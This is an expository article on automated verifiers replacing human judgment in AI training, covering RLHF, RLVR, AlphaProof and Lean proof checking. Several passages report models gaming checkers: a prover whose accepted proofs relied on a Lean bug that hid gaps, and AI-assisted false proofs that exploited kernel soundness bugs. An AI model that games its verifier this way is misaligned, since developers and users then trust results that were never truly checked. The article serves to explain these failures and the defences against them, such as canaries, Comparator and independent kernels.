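# Automated verification in place of human judgment in the training of AI systems

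## What a source of truth does in training, and what a person contributes to it

In AI training, automated verification is the use of a program to decide which of a system's outputs count as right. People used to do most of this work by labelling photographs, ranking pairs of chatbot replies and correcting bad answers, and developers adjusted the system to match. Proof checkers, software tests, comparisons among a system's own answers and separate models acting as judges now do a growing share of it. The *source of truth* is whatever finally settles, for training purposes, whether an output counts as right. A *verifier*, or checker, is a program or model that takes a task and an output and returns a verdict or a score. Its *criterion* is the standard it applies.

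Most of these systems are large language models, neural networks that produce text one small piece (a "token") at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution. Pre-training on a large amount of human writing sets those probabilities. The resulting model tends to reproduce the patterns in its data, including harmful and biased ones, as Coyne (2026) notes in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. Developers then train the model further, and for this they need a way to tell good outputs from bad.

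### Learning from scores

Given the task "What is 17 × 24?", a model might sample eight answers, two of which end in 408. A verifier compares each answer with a stored solution and returns 1 for those two and 0 for the other six. The training algorithm then changes the network's parameters slightly to make the tokens of the two accepted answers more probable and those of the rejected answers less probable. It repeats this over many thousands of tasks. Nobody shows the model how to multiply, and the only feedback on each answer is a single bit. The working that led to 408 also becomes more probable, even if it was wrong and reached 408 by luck.

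How much training changes the probability of each answer depends on how the answer scored relative to the others in its group. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the standard deviation. In the example, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each accepted answer gets a weight of +1.73 and each rejected one gets −0.58. If all eight answers fail or all eight pass, every score equals the mean and the group has no effect. Training of this kind therefore needs a model that already gets the task right some of the time.

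A verifier rarely covers everything that makes an output good, and a model under pressure from scores alone can drift towards strange text that happens to pass. Many set-ups therefore subtract a penalty for distance from the starting model. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gave to an output y, and p(y) the probability that the current model gives it, then

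KL(p‖p₀) = Σ p(y) · log [p(y) / p₀(y)],

with the sum running over all possible outputs. It is zero when the two models agree exactly and grows as they part. Lump the outputs into "right" and "wrong", and a model that goes from 25% right to 50% right has moved by 0.14 (in natural logarithms). Going to 99% costs 1.32.

Training then maximizes the average score minus β times this divergence, where the developers choose β. In the optimal solution, p(y) is proportional to p₀(y) · exp(score/β). If scores are 0 or 1, the probability of every accepted output relative to every rejected one rises by the same factor, e^(1/β). At β = 0.5 the factor is about 7.4, and a model that started with 25% of its outputs right ends with 71% right. At β = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000, and the model ends above 99.9%. Real training only approximates this optimum, but the formula shows how much the result depends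 on the verifier. A wrong output that the verifier accepts (a *false positive*) is boosted by the same factor as a right one. A right output that the verifier rejects (a *false negative*) becomes less likely relative to the accepted outputs, just as rejected errors do. The penalty keeps the model near its starting point but contains no information about which outputs are right.

### From human rankings to programs that score

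For some years the scores came mainly from human preferences, through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The classic example is OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022). In the simplest pipeline, as Coyne describes it, annotators rank several outputs for the same prompt, and developers combine the rankings if more than one person judged the outputs. A *reward model* then learns to predict the rankings, and reinforcement learning raises the probability of outputs that the reward model scores highly.

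The reward model usually uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, which *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) gives as the standard choice. Each reply gets a number r, and the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). If A's number is higher by 1, about 73% of comparisons should favour A, and if it is higher by 2, about 88% should. Developers fit the numbers to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The reward model can then score any number of new outputs without further human judgments. RLHF had already replaced the person in most of the training loop with a statistical model of the person's choices.

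Such a copy is least reliable on outputs unlike those the annotators compared, and optimization tends to lead to outputs of that kind. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* reports that reward models are still vulnerable to *reward hacking*, which means passing the verifier's check without doing what the task was meant to require, and that they have brought only limited gains on hard reasoning problems.

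Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps the same training loop but replaces the reward model with a program. The program extracts the final answer and compares it with a known solution, or compiles the generated code and runs it against tests. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) divides the further training of language models into three kinds: imitation of examples, which teaches form; preference tuning, which teaches taste through outputs scored by a learned judge; and RLVR, which teaches judgment through outputs scored by a program.

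Changing the scorer also changes what makes training hard. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, attributes the difficulty of RLHF to noisy and varied human choices, from which developers must estimate a hidden quantity. Under RLVR, the verdict is often nearly free of noise, but positive verdicts may be rare, and the difficulty is finding any success to reinforce (as in the group of eight failures above). The survey treats RLVR as a complement to RLHF because a program can usually check only a narrow notion of quality. Treating it as a complement seems right for any task that nobody has managed to write a check for.

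### Measurement and decision

What a program can take over depends on what the person was doing. Suppose the owner of an online shop asks a model to repair a program that gives wrong order totals when a customer uses a voucher, and the model returns a patch. Whether the patched program runs, and what total it gives for an order of 100 euros with a 10-euro voucher and 20% tax, does not depend on anyone's opinion. If a reviewer reads the patch and believes that the total will be 108 euros when it is 110, running the program will correct her. In this role the person supplies a *measurement*, which can be mistaken and which a better instrument can in principle replace.

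Running the code can't settle whether the total should be 108 or 110. Taking the voucher off before tax gives (100 − 10) × 1.2 = 108, and taking it off after tax gives 120 − 10 = 110. Both programs run without errors, so the owner has to decide which total she wants, unless tax law already determines it. She also has to decide whether the patch may rename a function that the shop's other software uses. A developer can then write each decision as a test, such as "this order must total 108". The test is a *specification*, a criterion precise enough for a machine to apply to any number of patches.

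Coyne makes a similar distinction within RLHF, between three roles for annotators. They may extend the designers' judgments to new cases, give evidence about some fact, or have the authority to decide how a system behaves, as representatives of a wider public. Judging whether a model states a medication dosage correctly calls for evidence, while it is up to the company whether the model's tone is excited or neutral. One of his cases involves both a fact and a decision. Who won the 2020 American election is a fact, but he argues that whether a model should take a stance on it or decline to answer should be decided with democratic input.

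Annotators may do the same task whether they are standing in for the designers, reporting a fact or expressing their own views, but the difference shows in how developers treat disagreement. In 2022, InstructGPT's developers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and when choosing annotators they tended to drop candidates who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Researchers at Anthropic that year mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them by agreement. Discarding outliers makes sense when annotators are meant to reproduce the designers' judgment or report a fact, but not when their own views are supposed to count.

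The line holds even though what people want is also a fact, one that a good enough model could predict. Coyne accepts part of this point, since he treats whether song lyrics are offensive as a question about what a community thinks, on which annotators can give evidence. But that evidence is about people, and no study of the lyrics alone could replace them. The difference also shows in practice when a prediction and a person disagree. If a model predicts that the shop owner wants 110 and she says, having understood the question, that she wants 108, the prediction was wrong, whereas if she says that the program outputs 108 and it outputs 110, she was wrong.

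### Why checking can cost less than producing

Replacing a human measurement with an automated check is worthwhile only if the check is practical to run. For many tasks, checking an answer takes far less effort than producing it, which Wei calls "asymmetry of verification" in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*. A sudoku, for example, takes a long time to solve, but a quick look at its rows, columns and boxes shows whether the solution is right.

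A test that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977 allows exact statements about the saving. Somebody hands over three n × n matrices A, B and C and claims that A × B = C. The obvious check is to multiply A by B again. That means n multiplications for each of n² entries, as *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) counts them, or about n³ steps. Freivalds' test avoids the multiplication:

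1. Draw a random vector w of n entries, each 0 or 1 with equal probability.
2. Compute C × w.
3. Compute B × w, then multiply A by the result.
4. Accept if the two vectors are equal, and reject otherwise.

Each trial multiplies a matrix by a vector three times, which takes about 3n² steps. A correct C always passes, and a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/2. To see why, let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry d in some row i and column j. If every other entry of w is held fixed, switching the j-th entry from 0 to 1 changes the i-th component of D × w by d, so that component can be zero for at most one of the two settings. A wrong C therefore fails the test for at least half of all 0/1 vectors w.

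Ji, Mascagni and Li (2017), in *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification*, give a small example from a different kind of check. Let A have rows (2, 3) and (3, 4), and B rows (1, −6) and (1, 6). The true product has rows (5, 6) and (7, 6). A memory fault swaps its columns, which leaves (6, 5) and (6, 7). An older method that compares the sums of rows and columns misses this fault because all the sums still match. Freivalds' test uses one of four possible vectors, chosen at random. With (0, 0) and (1, 1), the wrong matrix passes. With (1, 0), the two sides are (6, 6) and (5, 7), and with (0, 1) they are (5, 7) and (6, 6), so the test rejects the matrix in both cases. The wrong matrix therefore passes one trial with probability exactly 1/2.

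A wrong product passes k independent trials with probability at most 2^−k, which for 20 trials is 1 in 1,048,576. For matrices of 1,000 rows, 20 trials take about 60 million steps, compared with a billion for ordinary multiplication. For 10,000 rows, they take 0.6% as many steps as ordinary multiplication. *Efficiently Correcting Matrix Products* (2016) credits Freivalds with opening up the study of certifying algorithms, which return an answer with easily checked evidence for it. The random draw also matters for training, though Freivalds did not have that use in mind. An optimizer can find and exploit an error that a fixed check always misses, as the comparison of sums misses swapped columns. It has no such error to exploit when the vector is drawn at random after the answer is submitted.

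Checking an answer does not always take less work than producing it. *Maverick* (2026), which applies the test to the computations inside a language model, points out that the test saves nothing when a single matrix is multiplied by a vector, because the check then takes as much work as the calculation. Some checks are even harder than the work itself. Writing a short program may take a minute, while showing that it behaves correctly on every possible input may take weeks or prove impossible. For example, it is easy to test the shop's patch on one order, but hard to show that it works on every order.

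### Board games, where the rules are the whole criterion

The rules of chess define winning, so nobody has to decide what it should mean. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), by Silver, Hubert and colleagues at DeepMind, describes AlphaZero, a program that relies on this. Given only the rules, it starts from random play and plays against itself. Under the rules, each game ends with a result z of −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw or +1 for a win. AlphaZero's neural network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate v of z. Training reduces the squared error (z − v)² and shifts the move probabilities towards the moves favoured by a search ahead from the position.

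Stockfish, then among the strongest chess programs, judged who stood better using features that human experts had written and tuned, such as the value of a bishop pair or the safety of the king. AlphaZero used no such features. It surpassed Stockfish after four hours of training and lost none of the 100 games in their match, though 5,000 specialised processors generated its training games, so the short time is a poor guide to how much computing it needed. Doing without hand-written features was a greater advantage in Go. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, reports that no scientist had managed to find successful hand-written rules of thumb for the game. People could still tell exactly who had won, even though they could not say what makes a Go position good.

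Even for these games, Silver and colleagues made a few small decisions about scoring. They stopped chess and shogi games that ran past a maximum length and counted them as draws, and they scored Go games under the Tromp–Taylor rules. The rest of the criterion came from the rules of each game, whereas a request to repair a shop's software doesn't come with rules for judging the result.

### Three families of criteria and the receding-supervision ladder

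Outside games, the criteria developers use fall into three families. *Formal* criteria are written out for a program to apply, such as a mathematical statement that a proof must establish, a test suite, or an answer key. *Consistency-based* criteria depend on whether outputs agree with one another, or whether claims fit together logically. *Learned* criteria are stored in the parameters of a trained model, such as a reward model or a *judge model* (a language model that scores outputs).

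In the voucher example, a formal test that requires 108 rejects every patch that gives 110. A consistency-based method might sample twenty patches and reward the total that most of them give, which is 110 if most subtract the voucher after tax. A judge model scores the patch by criteria that come from its training and instructions, which may or may not include the owner's wish.

Yang and colleagues order training methods by how much people must still provide during learning. They call this ordering a ladder of receding supervision.

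| Level | Where the rewards and the tasks come from |
|---|---|
| L0 | A person supplies an answer, preference or judgment for each training instance |
| L1 | A reward model, rubric or judge model applies human criteria to many outputs |
| L2 | Rewards come from the model's confidence, agreement among samples, available references or observable outcomes; tasks still come mostly from outside |
| L3 | The training process also generates, finds or selects tasks and environments; people set broad goals, constraints and starting conditions |
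| L4 | Rewards, tasks and model adapt together in one loop; people supply intent, safety constraints and independent oversight |

RLHF spans L0 and L1 because the rankings are judgments on single instances, while the reward model is reusable. In RLVR, an answer key stays at L0 because every new problem needs a new answer, even though the scoring is automatic. AlphaZero belongs much higher because one fixed set of rules scored 44 million chess games that the program generated itself.

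Yang and colleagues say that the ladder does not measure capability, reliability or alignment, and that it leaves out the human knowledge already built into data and tools. At each higher level, people do less of the recurring work, most of which is measurement. They still supply the intent even at L4, which Yang and colleagues present as an idealized loop. The kinds of error also change between levels. Rewards based on confidence or agreement can reinforce a mistake that all of a model's outputs share, incomplete tests can favour behaviour that nobody intended, and tasks that a system generates for itself may be invalid, too easy or too hard.

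## Proof checkers as the judge, and how far the checker can be trusted

Outside board games, mathematical proof comes closest to a task that can be judged entirely by its rules. A proof in a formal language must follow fixed rules of inference, and a program can check every step. A *proof assistant* is software in which people or models write such proofs as code. AI developers mostly use Lean, which Leonardo de Moura created. Lean's users maintain Mathlib, a large shared library of definitions and theorems.

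### From source code to verdict

Programming languages give every value a type, such as "whole number" or "text". Lean treats a mathematical statement as a type too, and a proof as a value of that type. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example that if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true. The proof is a function that takes a pair ⟨hp, hq⟩, in which hp proves P and hq proves Q, and returns ⟨hq, hp⟩. This pair has the required type, "Q and P". A function that returned the original pair would give a value of type "P and Q", and Lean would reject it.

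Nobody wants to write a long proof in this form, so Lean builds it from something shorter:

1. A person or model writes source code, which consists of the statement and usually a list of *tactics*, short commands such as "simplify" or "split into cases".
2. Lean *elaborates* the code. It runs the tactics, each of which changes the list of goals still to prove, and assembles a *proof term* that contains every logical step.
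3. The *kernel*, a small part of Lean, checks that the proof term has the type given by the statement.
4. If the check succeeds, Lean records the theorem, and later proofs can use it.

A tactic can contain many mistakes without doing harm, because the kernel should reject any wrong proof term it produces. This matters because users can extend elaboration with their own notation and tactics, and the code for these can run almost any program while Lean processes the file.

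A kernel's approval also depends on the proof's axioms, which are statements accepted without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three standard axioms, but an author can leave a gap in a proof with the placeholder `sorry`, which Lean treats as an axiom and normally reports in a warning. Anyone who relies on the kernel's approval therefore has to know which statement it accepted and which axioms the proof used.

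### Training a prover on the kernel's verdicts

AlphaProof, which Hubert and colleagues built at Google DeepMind, applies AlphaZero's method to Lean. A position is a list of assumptions and goals, a move is a tactic, and the game ends when the proof is complete or the system reaches its computing limit. Chess always starts from the same position, but a prover needs many different statements to practise on. People had written far fewer of these statements in Lean than in ordinary language.

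The team therefore trained a translator. Experts translated about 2,500 problems into Lean by hand, and the team fine-tuned the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro on an expanded set of these examples. The translator then retranslated problems that experts had already translated. A version of AlphaProof limited to little computation tried to prove each new translation equivalent to the expert's, and the translations it proved equivalent became further training data. The translator eventually turned about one million problems into about 80 million formal statements, many of them alternative versions of the same problem. This took around 100,000 days of computing on one of Google's TPU chips, while AlphaProof's main reinforcement learning took about 80,000.

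AlphaProof's neural network first trained on code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 steps from human proofs in Mathlib. Given a position, it suggests tactics and estimates how many steps remain. A search tries out the suggestions in Lean and repeatedly follows the tactic a with the highest value of

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (n(a) + 1).

Here P(a) is the network's probability for the tactic, adjusted by a temperature setting, n(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries from that position, and c is a factor that grows slowly. Q(a) equals γ^(steps left − 1), where γ is a constant below 1 and the steps left include the tactic itself. If γ were 0.9, Q would be 1 for a tactic that finishes the proof and 0.53 for one that leaves six further steps. The rest of the formula favours rarely tried tactics. With P = 0.2 and N = 100, it adds 2c for an untried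 tactic and 0.2c for one tried nine times.

AlphaProof receives a reward of −1 for each tactic, which favours short proofs. When a tactic splits a goal into parts that all need proof, only the longest branch counts. If the parts need three and five more tactics, the total is −6 (one for the split and five for the longer branch) instead of −9. Two parts of four tactics each would give −5, so the rule encourages AlphaProof to divide problems evenly.

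Hubert and colleagues train AlphaProof's network only on successful searches. The network learns to predict the tactics in verified proofs and the number of steps that remained at each point. If a correct proof runs out of time, the network loses a training example but doesn't learn to avoid the proof's steps. A false positive would do more damage, because the network would learn to imitate an invalid proof. During the search, AlphaProof's software uses temporary axioms to set some goals aside while it works on others. The team therefore runs every finished proof through the standard Lean program again, together with the full statement, and checks that it uses only the three standard axioms.

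For the hardest problems, AlphaProof keeps training after it receives the problem. A language model writes hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, such as special cases and generalizations, and AlphaProof practises on these until it proves the original or reaches its compute limit. Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on 258 past non-geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and 189 from the Putnam competition for undergraduates.

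| Average computing per problem | IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes on one TPU | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 hours on one TPU | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days, with practice on variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days, with practice on variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five human contestants solved. Each problem took two to three days of practice on variants of it, while human contestants have only hours. A separate geometry system solved a fourth problem. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers gave all four solutions full marks under the competition's rules, for a total of 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold.

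### Why a mistranslated problem is still practice

Many of the 80 million statements did not match the original problems. Shortly before the 2024 IMO, a panel of about three Lean experts checked the translator's versions of 50 olympiad problems and judged 60% correct. For combinatorics problems, the figure was 33%.

AlphaProof could learn even from the wrong translations. Suppose the problem is to prove that every prime number greater than 2 is odd, and the translation leaves out "greater than 2". The formal statement is false because 2 is prime and even. The training software randomly assigns each attempt to either prove or disprove the statement, so AlphaProof can earn its reward by giving 2 as a counterexample. The kernel correctly accepts this disproof, and the network learns which tactics work on goals of that kind, even though the statement differs from the original problem.

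Some mistranslations waste computing time. If a statement's assumptions contradict each other, any conclusion follows in a few steps, and AlphaProof learns little from proving it. To reduce this waste, the software that assigns problems gives low priority to statements AlphaProof has proved several times in a row and drops those it has disproved. AlphaProof may also get too little useful practice in subjects that the translator handles badly. It solved 20% of the past IMO problems in combinatorics, compared with 76% in number theory, though combinatorics problems may be harder to prove as well as harder to translate.

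When the aim is to solve a particular problem, proving a mistranslated version doesn't solve it. Experts translated the 2024 IMO problems by hand, and were unable to translate one combinatorics problem throughout the first day. Some problems also required an answer, such as all functions with a certain property, so Gemini proposed 500 candidates for each. AlphaProof disproved 99% of the wrong candidates for one problem and 98% for another, but only 7% for the hardest.

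### Proofs that never reached the kernel

A kernel can check only what the rest of the software passes to it. The Chinese company DeepSeek presented a prover in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025), and some of the model's accepted proofs depended on a bug in Lean. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) traces examples on Putnam problems to Lean 4.9.0. A command that searches the library for useful theorems had left a goal unproved without reporting an error. An unrelated error then stopped Lean before it could warn about the gap or send the theorem to the kernel, and Lean silently dropped the theorem. A scoring program that looked for error messages found none and counted the proof as a success.

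*Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) reports that the same model produced what looked like a normal induction proof of a 1997 Putnam problem. The proof compiled, and a text search for `sorry` found nothing, but the list of axioms it used included the one that stands for a gap. Other researchers changed their checks after the discovery. *Prover Agent* (2025) checked each file with a full build instead of an interactive session, and took its comparison figures from a corrected version of DeepSeek's paper.

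The episode started an argument on Zulip, the Lean users' chat forum. In *A more robust RL pipeline?*, GasStationManager (2025) argued that a model that explores enough will find any flaw in its checker and exploit it if doing so is rewarded, so that fixing each bug would lead to a constant arms race. Jason Rute thought good engineering could reduce the code that must be trusted to a small, heavily inspected core. He believed the scoring software had relied too much on the outer layers of Lean, and that it needed to compare the statement before and after the proof and check the axioms. He also doubted that the model had cheated knowingly, since it may have taken the faulty command for a legitimate step.

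GasStationManager proposed adding false statements to the training problems as "canaries". A proof of one would expose a fault in the checker. Another version adds both a statement and its negation, which cannot both have valid proofs. Rute pointed out that a model might not try to prove something obviously false, and GasStationManager worried that discarding models caught this way might favour models that avoid the canaries. AlphaProof routinely tries both to prove and to disprove statements, so checking whether it has ever done both for the same statement would give a similar warning with little extra work.

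GasStationManager also tried language models as reviewers. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 both spotted the gap in one of DeepSeek's invalid proofs. But both models also rejected a proof that the checkers had accepted, because the models could not follow its chained tactics. The trial covered only a few proofs, and today's models are much stronger than these two from spring 2025. Still, a reviewer that rejects sound proofs would remove good training examples as well as bad ones.

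Faults outside the kernel continued to turn up. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, described a very short, invalid proof that Lean marked as correct. The company found the fault, in a low-level function for cutting up text, while using GPT-5.6 to review code. It affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, but the kernel's logic was sound.

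### Bugs in the kernel itself

Rute had acknowledged that an ingenious exploit might still find a real bug in the kernel. In March 2026, a search with Claude found seven bugs in the kernel of Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that Isabelle and many other proof assistants have had soundness bugs too. A soundness bug lets a checker accept a proof of False, the statement that is never true, and any theorem can then be "proved" from it.

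On 22 July, the release notes of Lean (2026) announced a fix for a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Only hostile code running in the same process as the kernel could exploit the bug, and such code already had cruder ways to make Lean accept a bad proof, so the bug added little danger.

Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that contained no visible gap. The conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Mathematicians have neither proved nor refuted the conjecture. Kumar's file passed both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, a separate kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust.

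skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes at length from de Moura's explanation of the failure. Lean's kernel had skipped a check on one argument in certain nested data types. Lean's normal processing would have caught a badly formed expression there, but code that sent a definition straight to the kernel could hide one. Nanoda did check that argument but had an unrelated bug in another check. The false proof used an expression that Lean's kernel never inspected and that the old version of nanoda wrongly accepted. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of False and reported it, and the developers had a fix an hour later.

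Nanoda's bug became public, and its developers fixed it, about a week before Lean's bug was reported. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report. If it had, the episode is weaker evidence of how easily a model can find two new bugs at once, though it still shows that a single file can exploit both.

The Collatz case prompted a wider search for faults. On 10 August, Lean (2026) published notes listing twelve kernel changes, some of which fix soundness bugs while others only add protection. On 21 August, Lean (2026) reported further fixes, including one for a bug that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found with the company's internal models. An OpenAI agent had then built two different exploits for it. Finding and reporting such bugs makes the checker safer, but a model that finds one during training is under no pressure to report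 it and is rewarded if the false proof passes.

### Isolation and independent kernels

The Lean FRO, the organization that develops Lean, built a program called Comparator for proofs from people or models whom the reader has no reason to trust. As Reservoir's *Comparator* explains, it needs two files. The person who wants a theorem proved supplies a challenge file with the statement and a gap where the proof belongs. The other side supplies a solution file with the same statement and a proof. Comparator then does the following:

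1. It builds each file in a sandbox, an enclosure that limits what the code can read or change.
2. It exports the resulting definitions and proof terms as data, so that it need not load the solution's compiled files.
3. It checks that the theorem is the same in both files, including every definition that the statement uses.
4. It checks that the proof uses only the permitted axioms.
5. It sends the solution's exported contents through the kernel again.

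These steps would expose a dropped theorem, a hidden gap or a changed definition. They also limit what a person has to read. Reservoir gives the example of a 2026 result by L. Alpöge about how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Erdős had conjectured an upper bound of the form n^(1 + C/log log n), with one constant C for all large n. The result is that for every C there are arbitrarily large sets of points that exceed this bound. A reader who confirms that the challenge file expresses this claim can leave checking the proof code to Comparator.

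The guarantee holds only if the sandbox is secure, the challenge file and everything it imports are trustworthy, and the user has not compiled the solution beforehand, since hostile code could have altered the challenge. Some tasks also leave a definition for the solver to fill in. If the task is to decide whether a conjecture is true, a solver could define the answer as the conjecture itself and prove the two equivalent without settling whether the conjecture is true. Reservoir therefore calls for another check, possibly by a person, whenever a task leaves a definition open.

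Comparator also depends on the kernel, so it could not stop the Collatz exploit, as Lean's emergency release notes (Lean, 2026) acknowledge. Hulin's bug did not affect Comparator's users, because exploiting it required hostile code inside the kernel's process. Of the twelve kernel changes listed on 10 August, two fix soundness bugs that affected Comparator's users.

Users can add nanoda to Comparator, and a false theorem then has to get past both kernels. How much this helps depends on whether the two share faults. Lean's notes and de Moura's postmortem record what happened with five faults in the official kernel or the software beneath it:

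| Fault | Result with a separate kernel |
|---|---|
| Missing check in nested data types (Collatz) | An old nanoda accepted the file through its own bug |
| Wrong test of whether an expression is a proposition | Nanoda accepted the false proof too |
| Stored results that made equality depend on the order of questions | Nanoda rejected both exploits |
| Memory corruption when a counter overflowed | Nanoda was unaffected |
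| Errors in an outside library for large numbers | Kernels that do not use the library catch them |

A second kernel such as nanoda helps most against faults in the underlying software, because it does not run on Lean's runtime system. It helps less where the rules are intricate and two programmers can make the same mistake. Another checker, lean4lean, had the Collatz bug because its code for the relevant data types is a translation of the official kernel's. The Lean developers believe that lean4lean did not have the bug in the test for propositions.

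Multiplying the failure rates of two kernels can understate the chance that both fail on the same file. Even when their bugs are unrelated, an optimizer can search for a file that triggers a bug in each. Unlike Freivalds' randomized test, both kernels apply fixed procedures that a model can probe repeatedly.

### What a proof of soundness must assume

A more ambitious defence is to prove that the checker is correct. Mario Carneiro and others are working towards such a proof in Lean with lean4lean, but they have not finished the part about nested data types. Kumar co-authored Candle, a checker for a simpler logic, whose correctness proof is finished and extends to the machine code.

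Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (1931) limits what such a proof can establish. It applies to any formal theory T that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. Proofs are finite strings of symbols, so one can number them and express "T never proves a contradiction" as a statement about numbers, written Con(T). The theorem states that if T is consistent, T cannot prove Con(T).

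The argument uses a sentence G that amounts to "T does not prove G". If T did prove G, T could verify that proof and so prove that G is provable, which contradicts G. A consistent T therefore does not prove G. This reasoning is simple enough to carry out within T, so T proves "if Con(T), then G". If T could also prove Con(T), it would prove G, which a consistent T cannot do.

A proof checker for a logic L is sound if it is *faithful*, meaning that it accepts only proofs that the written rules of L allow, and if L is *consistent*, meaning that those rules never lead to False. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem does not rule out proving faithfulness in L, but it implies that L can prove its own consistency only if L is inconsistent and therefore proves everything.

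A full soundness proof for a logic must therefore assume something stronger than that logic. In a 2019 thesis, Carneiro showed that the logic of an earlier version of Lean is consistent if standard set theory is consistent with the existence of certain very large infinite sets, called inaccessible cardinals. Most mathematicians who work with such assumptions consider them safe, but proving them consistent would take still stronger assumptions, so at some point people must accept an assumption without such a proof.

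In practice, faithfulness has been the problem. De Moura describes the Collatz bug as an error in the implementation, not in the underlying theory. A completed proof of faithfulness would have ruled it out, and Gödel's theorem does not prevent such a proof. The proof would need a full written definition of the logic, but Lean's present version lacks one, so in some cases the kernel's behaviour is the only definition. The proof must also be checked, and a faulty Lean kernel might accept a wrong proof that a Lean kernel is correct, which is a good reason to use a different proof assistant as well. Even then, the compiler, the operating system and the hardware have to work.

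### A wager on expert scrutiny

In September 2026, two specialists made a public bet of $256 on whether a false AI-generated proof would fool Lean experts. The "yes" side wins if, within a year, someone publishes such a proof, it passes Comparator, at least two experienced Lean programmers examine and discuss it, and nobody finds the flaw for at least 48 hours. The flaw can be a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong statement.

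The person who bet "yes" works in formal methods and computer security. He expects developers to put much more reinforcement learning into theorem proving because its rewards are easy to compute, and he expects the resulting models to cheat, as models trained this way have done in other areas. People are poor at noticing tricks in code written to mislead them. Security researchers have also broken systems through physical effects in memory chips that no specification mentioned, so he sees no reason to assume that the list of possible attacks is complete.

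His opponent, who programs Lean's extension system, also expects more kernel bugs and models that exploit them. He bets on "no" because he thinks experts will catch the exploits quickly. Hostile code has to call unusual functions, which a reviewer can search for. Comparator's exported data cannot run code, so an expert can load it into a clean copy of Lean and examine it in many ways. A trick that gets past the kernel will probably fail somewhere else. For example, if the malformed definition from the Collatz file is written as ordinary source code, Lean rejects it before it reaches the kernel. He worries more about a small exploit buried in an enormous proof, since models can produce millions of lines of code.

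The Collatz case partly supports the answer "no". Three days passed between publication and the formal bug report, but reviewers, including Claude, could tell that the proof was a cheat. But this was an easy case, because a sudden disproof of a famous conjecture invites suspicion. Reviewers would be less suspicious of a false proof of something that most mathematicians already believe.

The argument for "no" also depends on experts having a reason to examine the proof. Nobody will spend two days on each of the millions of proofs that a model such as AlphaProof produces in training, where a false proof counts as a success as soon as the checker accepts it. Developers can rerun a sample through stricter checkers and plant canaries, but most verdicts will take effect without anyone reading the proof.

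The person who bet "no" admits that he gave little attention to errors in the statement itself. Such errors can occur even when Lean has no bug and every kernel correctly accepts the proof.

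## Whether the formal statement says what was meant

When a kernel accepts a proof, it certifies that the proof establishes a particular formal statement. It does not check whether that statement matches the sentence in the textbook or the question that somebody had in mind. A formal statement that differs in meaning from the informal claim it is supposed to express is a *misformalization*.

### One theorem in three versions

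The extreme value theorem says that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. On the real line, a compact set is one that is closed and bounded, such as the interval from 0 to 1 with both endpoints. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, give three Lean versions of the theorem, all of which Lean accepts as well-formed statements:

| Version | Assumptions | Conclusion | Status |
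|---|---|---|---|
| A | K is compact and nonempty; f is continuous on K | Some x in K satisfies f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K | True, and what the theorem means |
| B | K is compact; f is continuous on K | The same as in A | False |
| C | K is compact and nonempty; f is continuous on K | For every y in K, some x in K satisfies f(y) ≤ f(x) | True, but trivial |

Version B fails because the empty set is compact. Every function on it is continuous, but it contains no x at which a maximum could occur. Mathematicians leave out "nonempty" in conversation because nobody would ask for the maximum of a function on the empty set.

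Version C has the right assumptions but puts "for every" and "some" in the wrong order. It allows a different x for each y, so one can always choose x = y, and the conclusion holds even without compactness or continuity. For example, it holds for f(x) = x on the numbers strictly between 0 and 1. This function has no largest value, since every point has another to its right where f is larger, so the conclusion of C does not imply that a maximum exists.

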